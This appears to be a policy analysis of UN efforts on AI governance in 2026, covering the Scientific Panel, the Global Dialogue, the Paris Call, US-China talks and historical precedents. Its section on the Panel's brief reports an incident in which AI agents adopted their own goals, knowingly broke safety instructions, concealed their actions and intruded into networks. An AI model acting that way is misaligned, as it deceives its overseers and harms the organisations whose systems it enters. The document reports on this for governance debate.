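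The report covered seven fields, from the economy to human rights and child safety. It found that the software tasks AI agents can handle were doubling in size every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. At that rate, the tasks grow three- to eightfold in a year. An annual report goes out of date quickly at that pace, so the power to publish briefs between reports is important.

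In July the Panel planned briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. Its first brief was instead about the Hugging Face incident. The Panel published it on 21 September, the same day as the Call, and labelled it an advance unedited version.

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, covers misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that conflict with what people intended. As evidence, it cites disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation, and wider research. The Assembly asked the Panel to synthesise existing research and gave it no power to demand a company's records, so the brief depends on a public record with gaps, including the weeks that OpenAI left out of METR's review.

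The Panel's main conclusion was that people's success in stopping these agents doesn't show that they could stop more capable ones. Greater ability can help a misaligned system find loopholes and hide what it is doing. The Panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but it declined to treat that uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable.

*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, draws two lessons. The ordinary one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The more worrying one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal their actions. Better network security would address the first problem but only contain the second, and perhaps not for long if agents learn to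 plan around it.

The Panel also suggested that AI safety may now concern the shared security of states, and not only how companies run themselves, because a failure at one company can spread across borders. France made a similar argument for a Council meeting, and Bengio briefed the Council two days later. The Panel made no recommendations, but it reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments.

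On 6 October, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected to this framing in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. Dignum had served on the 2023 advisory body. They argue that the Panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and neglected corporate liability, a well-tried remedy. They also question the Panel's choice of case and consider the Panel opaque.

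The criticism of the framing is only partly fair, since the Panel named poor security practice as the immediate lesson. The causes are also compatible, because a company can be careless with a misaligned system. But the point about liability is good, since the Panel could have described liability law as an option without prescribing it, just as it described incident reporting in aviation. The complaint about opacity resembles Britain's request in February. Readers can judge a finding by 40 experts more easily if they know how the experts settled their disagreements.

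### The first Global Dialogue, Geneva, July 2026

The resolution describes the Dialogue as a platform for discussing cooperation and sharing experience. It meets once a year for up to two days, and governments take part alongside companies, researchers and civil society. Participants don't negotiate a text. Two co-chairs appointed by the Assembly's president write a summary, which doesn't commit anyone else to what it says.

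The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, co-chaired it. All 193 member states could take part, but delegations came from 163, according to Stokel-Walker. More than 3,000 participants and over 1,000 organisations attended. López and Tammsaar had spent six months on consultations, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions.

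They organised the agenda around four themes:

- AI's opportunities and its social and economic implications
- the divide between countries in access to AI
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- human rights and human oversight

The broad agenda gave every government something to discuss, but left little time for frontier AI, which fell mostly under the third theme.

*A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that Secretary-General Guterres used the meeting to announce a child safety pledge, a capacity-building network, a Global Fund for AI and a scheme for environmental transparency. He also called for all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030. The initiatives were the most tangible results, but the Secretary-General's announcements don't oblige any member state to pay for them.

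Governments had ranked capacity-building first in the consultations, but speakers in Geneva wanted different things from the UN. Guterres called for a global governance system. White House adviser Katie Strickland spoke of AI adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. Her emphasis fits Washington's objection to a global governance system.

The EU's position was more modest than Guterres's. In the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), Roberto Viola of the European Commission warned against a race to the bottom and asked for timely information-sharing about frontier AI. His standard for success, which almost any meeting could meet, was more clarity about opportunities and challenges and a willingness to keep working together.

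Tony Oweke, the former Kenyan adviser who helped secure the creation of both bodies, told Stokel-Walker that technology companies had not taken part in any meaningful way when the UN discussed AI, though they later asked governments to work together on safety. Executives from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia did join the AI for Good Global Commission, which the UN's telecommunication agency launched that month. The commission's first priority was to connect people who are still offline, a worthy aim that puts no limits on those companies.

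### The second session, New York, May 2027

The Dialogue will meet next in New York in May 2027, alongside the UN's annual forum on science, technology and innovation. The Panel's next annual report is due to inform the discussions. For this second session, unlike the first, the co-chairs must hold consultations in which governments try "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance, the closest thing to a negotiation in the resolution.

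Those understandings will feed into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, which the resolution assigns to the Assembly's 82nd session, from September 2027 to September 2028. Oweke's estimate of "next year or 2028" agrees with the resolution, but Tanner and colleagues place the review in May too. At the review, the Assembly may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue, and with what powers. The Panel's current members serve until February 2029, but the Dialogue has only one more session scheduled.

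In a paper funded by Norway, Camelli and de Mooij proposed using the first two sessions to prepare a roadmap with annexes that governments could negotiate. One annex would be a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Another would compare three ways to coordinate the UN's work on AI: a council, an interagency mechanism, or an observatory. Norway later started the Call with Finland, and if governments agreed to write the second annex, that annex would be a natural place to consider the Call's institution.

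### How the Call's institution could pass through the UN

The signatories of the Call want an institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states. A proposal for one could start with a finding by the Panel, then go to the Dialogue, and then to the Assembly for a resolution and negotiations.

The Panel can't endorse an institution, but it can supply evidence for one. Its September brief noted that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern, which is a strong argument for a shared office that collects reports. The planned brief on governance instruments could compare existing inspection systems. The proposal would stall at the Panel if companies withheld the facts or the Panel lacked the staff to study them.

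The Dialogue could turn such evidence into a political priority in May 2027. A common understanding generally requires everyone's consent, so the United States could reject any sentence about a new institution. Developing countries could also ask for computing power and training first. The most likely failure is a vague text that lists safety, access and human rights as priorities but doesn't mention the institution.

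The General Assembly is easier to persuade. Supporters can bring a resolution there without help from the Panel or the Dialogue, and the February vote shows that the United States can lose by a wide margin. The Assembly could create a UN body with technical staff who draft voluntary standards and call meetings.

A new body would need money, and the Charter requires a two-thirds majority for budget decisions. Supporters might get that majority, but the United States is the largest contributor to the UN's regular budget and has already cut its funding. The new body could end up like the Panel, which has a mandate but no budget of its own.

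Compulsory inspections would require a treaty negotiation, since the Assembly can't order a government to admit inspectors. That can take years, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty. The Assembly started that process in December 2006, with only the United States voting against. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus at the final conference in March 2013, so supporters took the text back to the Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority a few days later. The treaty entered into force in December 2014, eight years after the process began. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Russia has not joined.

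An AI treaty that began with the Compact's review in late 2027 and took eight years, as the arms treaty did, would enter into force in late 2035. Determined supporters can overcome a few objectors, as they did with the arms treaty, but they can't make the largest producers join. This is the most serious obstacle for AI, because a verification treaty without the United States and China would cover few of the most important laboratories.

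A smaller proposal might get further. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told Stokel-Walker that the UN should concentrate on problems that cross borders, and gave monitoring AI incidents as an example. An Assembly resolution could set up an office to receive voluntary reports and pass them to the Panel, without a treaty or inspectors. Governments could still choose not to report, but a country like Australia would have somewhere to report an intrusion and ask whether others had seen the same agent.

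### The choice of the next Secretary-General

Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, and by 4 December the Security Council had not agreed on a successor. The Council recommends one candidate, whom the Assembly then appoints. The recommendation needs nine votes and no veto. In the tenth straw poll, on 30 November, the leading candidates received these votes, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026):

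| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | Permanent members among those discouraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan (Costa Rica) | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh (United Arab Emirates) | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett (Guyana) | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi (Argentina) | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Only Grynspan had enough votes, but two permanent members opposed her. The ballots are secret, and Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026) relied on leaked results. The permanent members disagree about AI, among other subjects, but there is no public evidence that it decided anyone's vote.

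Grynspan, who leads the UN's trade and development agency, worries most about countries that AI could leave behind. She named the digital divide as one of three priorities for AI governance, according to 1 for 8 Billion's *Policy Profile*. She prefers to raise problems in informal meetings. Her last resort is Article 99 of the UN Charter, which lets the Secretary-General bring a threat to the Security Council's attention. With her as Secretary-General, the Council might first hear of an AI emergency in private.

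Grossi heads the International Atomic Energy Agency, the inspectorate that Støre held up as a model for AI. But he has called AI "in and by itself neutral" and is more interested in using it to modernise the UN than in governing it, according to Envoy's *AI Will Test the Next UN Secretary-General*. Its writer, Jérôme Crettol, sells AI tools for diplomacy and counts this in Grossi's favour.

Michelle Bachelet, a former president of Chile, and Macky Sall, a former president of Senegal, were also among the original four candidates in April. Bachelet called in 2021 for a moratorium on AI systems that threaten human rights. Sall feared dependence on foreign technology and suggested using AI for translation at the UN.

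Nusseibeh entered the race late. Her country's foreign minister signed the Call on its first day. Guyana, Rodrigues-Birkett's country, was not on the list of signatories by 24 September. This is weak evidence of what either candidate would do in office, because a Secretary-General may not take instructions from any government.

The choice of Secretary-General matters most in the early stages and much less for a treaty, which is up to governments. Guterres set up the 2023 advisory body, and without it the Panel and the Dialogue might not exist. His successor will find staff for both, decide how hard to pursue the Geneva initiatives, and recommend the Panel's next 40 members when the current terms end in 2029. The selection rules also discourage bold positions, since the United States could veto a candidate who campaigned for binding limits on American AI companies.

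If the Council doesn't decide by the end of December, some diplomats expect an under-secretary-general to act as caretaker. The May session could go ahead, because the Assembly mandated it. But a caretaker would have little authority to raise money for Guterres's Global Fund for AI, or to press governments for an ambitious text while they were still arguing over who should lead the UN.

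## What analysts concluded about international cooperation on AI

Joris de Mooij, reviewing the high-level week for New York University's Center on International Cooperation on 8 October, saw AI governance developing at three levels. Coalitions of like-minded states were forming, the United States and China had a narrow deal on AI incidents, and the UN's universal processes were still new. He suggested that the coalitions and the deal might eventually come together in those UN processes.

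This forecast is cautious and has no date. If it is right, diplomats working on the Call or the US–China channel are also preparing something for the UN, but if not, the three efforts compete for the same officials and attention.

A week earlier, in the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), de Mooij favored the UN because it alone brings in every country on formally equal terms, while the G7, the OECD and the series of AI summits do not. He admitted that this inclusiveness makes agreement harder and that countries will struggle to get beyond the lowest common denominator. His preference for the UN was already known from his January paper with Camelli, which has a chapter on why the UN must lead.

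His description fits late September well, though "like-minded" obscures the fact that the Call, Pax Silica and China's Shanghai organisation are coalitions with different goals.

### Whether coalitions feed the UN or replace it

The AI summits are the best evidence that coalitions' work can contribute to the UN's. *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, says the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England gave governments a shared vocabulary for the risks of frontier AI. The 28 countries that attended, including the United States and China, also backed an international scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio. Bengio now co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel, which does similar work for all 193 member states.

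Child safety is a second example. Tony Oweke told Stokel-Walker that France, Spain and UNICEF formed a coalition on it at a recent dialogue. The co-chairs of the first Global Dialogue then featured child protection prominently in their summary of 8 September, and Guterres has announced a child-safety pledge. But this was an easy case, because no government loses a strategic advantage by protecting children from chatbots.

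The later summits are less encouraging. At Seoul in 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to set up a network of safety institutes. The 2025 Paris summit turned to investment, and India's 2026 summit changed the emphasis again. CFR doubts that these attempts are forming anything coherent. Because their subject changes with the host, the summits can't reliably supply the UN with proposals.

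The Carnegie Endowment (2024) expected AI to end up under a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge, and warned that somebody would have to manage the fragmentation. *Can the UN close the global AI gap?*, from a Mexican university's Observatorio Global UDLAP, reports that there are already more than forty types of governance instrument for AI, many of them voluntary. These could be compatible, so the number alone doesn't prove that they conflict.

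The signatories of November's Paris Call, which France arranged outside the UN, will probably decide whether to go to the UN based on what they can get without it. They can compare test results among themselves, and the Call suggests they will. But they can't learn about incidents in the other 160 or so countries that way, so they most need those countries' cooperation on incident reporting.

Those other countries will have conditions. Jahangir and Hendrix (2026) report in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* that Pakistan, which had a seat on the Security Council that month, supported slowing frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". A coalition that ignored that warning would lose a government that already shares its main concern.

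### Whether the deal between the United States and China can widen

Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, gives reasons to doubt that a US-China deal would widen to more subjects or more countries. He describes the channel between the two governments as little more than an open line between Bessent and He Lifeng, with no standing body of technical experts behind it. He adds that Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans, not machines, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and that the two governments have not built on this principle since.

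That agreement has survived a change of president, but it has not spread, even where this looked easy. Britain, France and the United States made a similar commitment in 2022, so Russia is the only recognised nuclear power that has not made one.

China and the US agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). Those communications could eventually cover the military mistakes that most definitions of an AI incident leave out. They are separate from the AI channel, however, and crisis lines between the two militaries have a poor record.

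Washington accepts the channel partly because it is narrow, so adding countries would be harder. Bringing in Australia or Brazil would start to look like the global governance that Kratsios rejected. Each power could more easily pass warnings to its own partners, which wouldn't require the other's permission.

Yang's strongest point is about where AI now runs. On OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach many models, Chinese models grew from a small minority of traffic in February to a majority in September. They handled about two thirds of the text in what OpenRouter calls the Global South. Data from this one marketplace probably overstates the Chinese share of all AI use. But if a company in São Paulo runs a downloaded Chinese model and the model breaks into a bank, the US and Chinese governments may both be unaware of it.

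The United States and China have supported each other's AI resolutions in the General Assembly before. The US-led resolution of March 2024 had more than 120 co-sponsors, according to Mills (2026), in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*. China co-sponsored it, and that July the United States supported China's resolution on capacity-building. Both resolutions were non-binding, and the United States had a different president at the time.

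### What would count as the three meeting

American, Chinese and Norwegian diplomats may well all attend the second Global Dialogue on 3 and 4 May 2027, but this would count as a meeting only in the weakest sense, since they were also in the same room in Geneva.

A better test is whether the Call's signatories, the United States and China, and the Scientific Panel use the same definition of an AI incident. Bengio asked the Security Council for a common definition, Xinhua reported. The signatories could use it in reporting to one another, the United States and China in deciding when to use their channel, and the Panel in counting cases. If an AI agent from a Chinese developer entered a Kenyan ministry's computers, then under a common definition Kenya would know the incident was reportable, China couldn't easily call it a routine testing error, and the Panel could compare it with similar cases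 elsewhere. A common definition requires no new institution, so the United States could accept it without dropping its objection to global governance.

Countries could also cooperate on common tests for AI. Bilel Jamoussi, a standards official at the UN's telecommunication agency, called international standards the most practical entry point for cooperation on AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI*. His agency adopted a standard for benchmarking large general-purpose models in March 2025 and is turning it into a testing system. Standards also appeal to companies because meeting them lets a company sell in more countries.

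The standards official has a point, though his recommendation is predictable, since engineers from rival countries have agreed on technical formats for more than a century. But a benchmark mostly measures how well a model performs a task, and the trouble in July came from what agents did when a task looked impossible. A common standard for containing agents during tests would be more useful. The agency would also not be neutral. The Carnegie Endowment cites the agency's increasingly contentious leadership elections as a sign of how rivalry affects technical bodies.

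The three groups would converge most fully in a single institution whose duties they all accept, but this is unlikely before the Assembly reviews its AI bodies in its 2027–28 session. De Mooij thinks the months before May will decide whether wide participation turns into common political understanding. His view will look correct if the next co-chairs circulate a draft definition of an incident by then and the US government comments on it. The UN will find it much harder to bring the groups together later if each has already written its own definition.

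### How much the week achieved

On the eve of the general debate, Oweke told Stokel-Walker that the company heads' warnings created political momentum but were unlikely to change anything materially at the UN in the short run, because the UN had already settled its structure for AI and governments could not revise it until 2027 or 2028. He thought the main effect would be that leading AI companies engaged more with the UN.

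Oweke was largely right. No one reported the Council adopting any text, and Altman and Amodei briefed its members two days after his remarks appeared.

Bremmer (2026), a political scientist who served on the UN's 2023 advisory body, was more pessimistic. In *The world isn't governing AI fast enough*, he wrote that the United States and China appeared to be heading towards confrontation instead of cooperation on AI. AFP's report in New Vision, *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026), called the two countries' summit "short on breakthroughs", and Yang agreed with those who saw it as a missed opportunity.

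Elizabeth Cousens, who heads the United Nations Foundation, a charity that supports the UN's work, gave the best reply to the pessimists. In GZERO Media's *Is the world moving toward a global agreement on AI governance?* (2026), she said that governments were rapidly recognising the need to deal with AI safety, inequality and access, and that demand for international coordination was growing. The Call kept gaining signatories after its first day, which supports her view. The US–China channel also supports it, and suggests that the week achieved something.

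Creating demand for coordination is easier than coordinating, though. Cousens compares governments with their own past positions, while Bremmer compares them with the technology. Bremmer has the better case on safety, which depends on whether governments keep up with the technology. At the rate the Scientific Panel reported in July, the software tasks AI agents can handle will grow two- to threefold between the end of the general debate and the May session, where governments will at best agree on priorities.

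### Whether the UN is the right place

In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, published by the American think tank Brookings in February 2025, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues argued against putting one body in charge. They wrote that only networked and distributed governance can respond to the pace of AI development, and that governments should extend it rather than consolidate. On this view, the Call's institution would be a mistake if it gathered standards, verification and emergency meetings in one UN office.

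The objection that the UN is too slow is weaker than it was then. The Panel published its brief on the July attack about two months after OpenAI identified its agents as the source, which is fast for 40 experts from around the world. Governments are slow to agree, but a network has the same problem whenever its members disagree. Networks also leave out countries that have nothing to contribute yet, such as those with no AI safety institute, even though these countries can still suffer an attack.

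Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book on Google DeepMind, has a different objection. Shortly before the week, he told Higgins (2026), in *We are at a moment of peril with AI*, that regulation was urgent but that Europe would have to follow the United States' lead. If he is right, the Call's mostly European founders have been appealing to the wrong people. His view is plausible because advanced chips and AI capabilities are concentrated in the United States and China, as Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes. But the United States was moving away from binding rules, so Europe would have to wait for American regulation that might not come. Rules for the European market would at least give American companies a reason to ask Washington for compatible ones.

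Hickok and colleagues, who work at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American research and advocacy group, consider the UN a leading force in AI governance. They point to UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, with its tools for assessing how prepared a country is, and to a UN human rights report from the same year recommending that governments ban AI uses incompatible with human rights law. They also credit the UN with advancing talks on autonomous weapons. Their group advised the UN to create an international panel on AI and says its advice influenced the 2023 advisory body, so they are partly assessing their own success.

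The UN's record shows that it can produce widely shared principles, but endorsement does not ensure compliance. China runs the world's largest surveillance system, yet it endorsed UNESCO's recommendation, which says governments should not use AI for mass surveillance.

The weapons talks show how slowly the UN moves on military matters. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) judged military AI already too politicised for multilateral progress. The government experts whom Hickok and colleagues credit are still discussing a binding instrument. In late November, Guterres was still calling for urgent negotiations on a treaty he had wanted by the end of 2026.

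The UN looks more valuable to countries with no place in the smaller groups. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026), an August paper from the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, calls the Dialogue a rare opportunity while other avenues for international cooperation are shrinking rapidly. For those countries, the alternative to a slow UN may be no forum at all, a possibility the Brookings argument doesn't cover.

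Nighat Dad, a Pakistani lawyer who campaigns for digital rights, accepts that a seat in the Dialogue brings little influence over the leading AI companies. She told Stokel-Walker that only a few companies, and the governments of the countries where they are based, can slow AI development. She wants the UN to ensure that everyone else is more than the place where they compete. The UN could achieve some of this modest aim through incident reports and local testing, even if AI companies in San Francisco do not slow down.

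### How far the historical comparisons fit

Guterres told the Security Council in September 2025 that the world had dealt with dangerous technologies before, "from nuclear arms control to aviation safety" (UN News, 2025). Norway's prime minister made a similar point, citing the nuclear inspectorate.

Nuclear arms control offers some evidence that a deal between great powers can widen. In the summer of 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water, then opened the treaty to everyone. More than 100 countries signed within months. But the three powers didn't need inspectors because they could detect each other's explosions from a distance. Training a frontier AI model would be harder to detect, because although it uses a lot of electricity, from outside it looks much like any other work in a data centre.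 France and China refused to join the treaty and kept testing. The equivalent for AI would be a treaty without one of the main producers.

Aviation is the best precedent for de Mooij's hope about coalitions. In 1944, 52 countries signed the convention behind today's International Civil Aviation Organization. The Soviet Union did not join until 1970, but the organisation still worked and became nearly universal, so a coalition can begin without a superpower and grow. However, the United States, by far the largest aircraft maker, had convened the 1944 conference, whereas the Call began without either of the two leading producers of frontier AI. Aviation investigators could also examine wreckage, while the evidence of an AI failure is often in the developer's own logs.

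In *World Needs U.N. Convention on AI*, Terry Tamminen (2026), who once ran California's environmental agency, draws on climate change to argue for a UN convention, which Singapore and Türkiye also want. Climate change resembles AI in that everyone bears the harm while a few countries cause most of it. The Paris Agreement also shows that a treaty can survive a major power's departure, since it is still in force after the United States left it twice. But officials can estimate a country's emissions from the fuel it burns, and no comparable figure exists for how dangerous its AI models are. Climate negotiators have also had more than thirty years, and few people who worry about AI expect to have that long.

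Yang compares AI to disease. He thinks the Cold War hotline fits only part of the problem, because nuclear weapons belong to a few states that keep them in known places and control them through a chain of command. AI models spread widely, as germs do, so he wants an early-warning system. The comparison works well for downloadable models and for agents that move between networks, but less well for frontier models that a company keeps to itself, because these have a known owner who can switch them off. A doctor in any country can also take a sample from a sick patient, whereas the victim of an AI agent may have only a few traces in a server log, so an early-warning system for AI would need developers' help far more than disease surveillance needs help from drug companies.

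### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Some of these disputes are about facts and can be checked against later events. Bremmer will have been too pessimistic if Washington and Beijing hold their dialogue and one of them reports an incident through the channel. If the channel still has no staff by the May session, Yang's description will have been accurate. Networks of institutes and the Panel both publish dated findings, which can show whether the networks respond faster.

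The disagreement over whether the UN can act on AI without the United States is partly about what counts as acting. Transformer's September 2025 newsletter edition, *The UN can take on AI without Trump*, is right about creating bodies, as the vote of 117 to 2 on the Panel's members showed. Oweke thinks a UN role beyond frank discussion depends on convincing Washington, and that is true of restraining companies, because nobody can inspect an American laboratory over the US government's objection.

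Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. If a network of ten countries could run an incident system by next spring, and the UN could run one for all 193 members by 2030, someone who mainly fears a catastrophe in the next two years should choose the network. Aneja and Gupta could reply that rules made without most of the world will serve those who made them. Pakistan's government supports a slowdown but worries about who would control it. To address that worry, the Call's signatories may have to accept an agreement that takes longer to reach but that more countries will keep.
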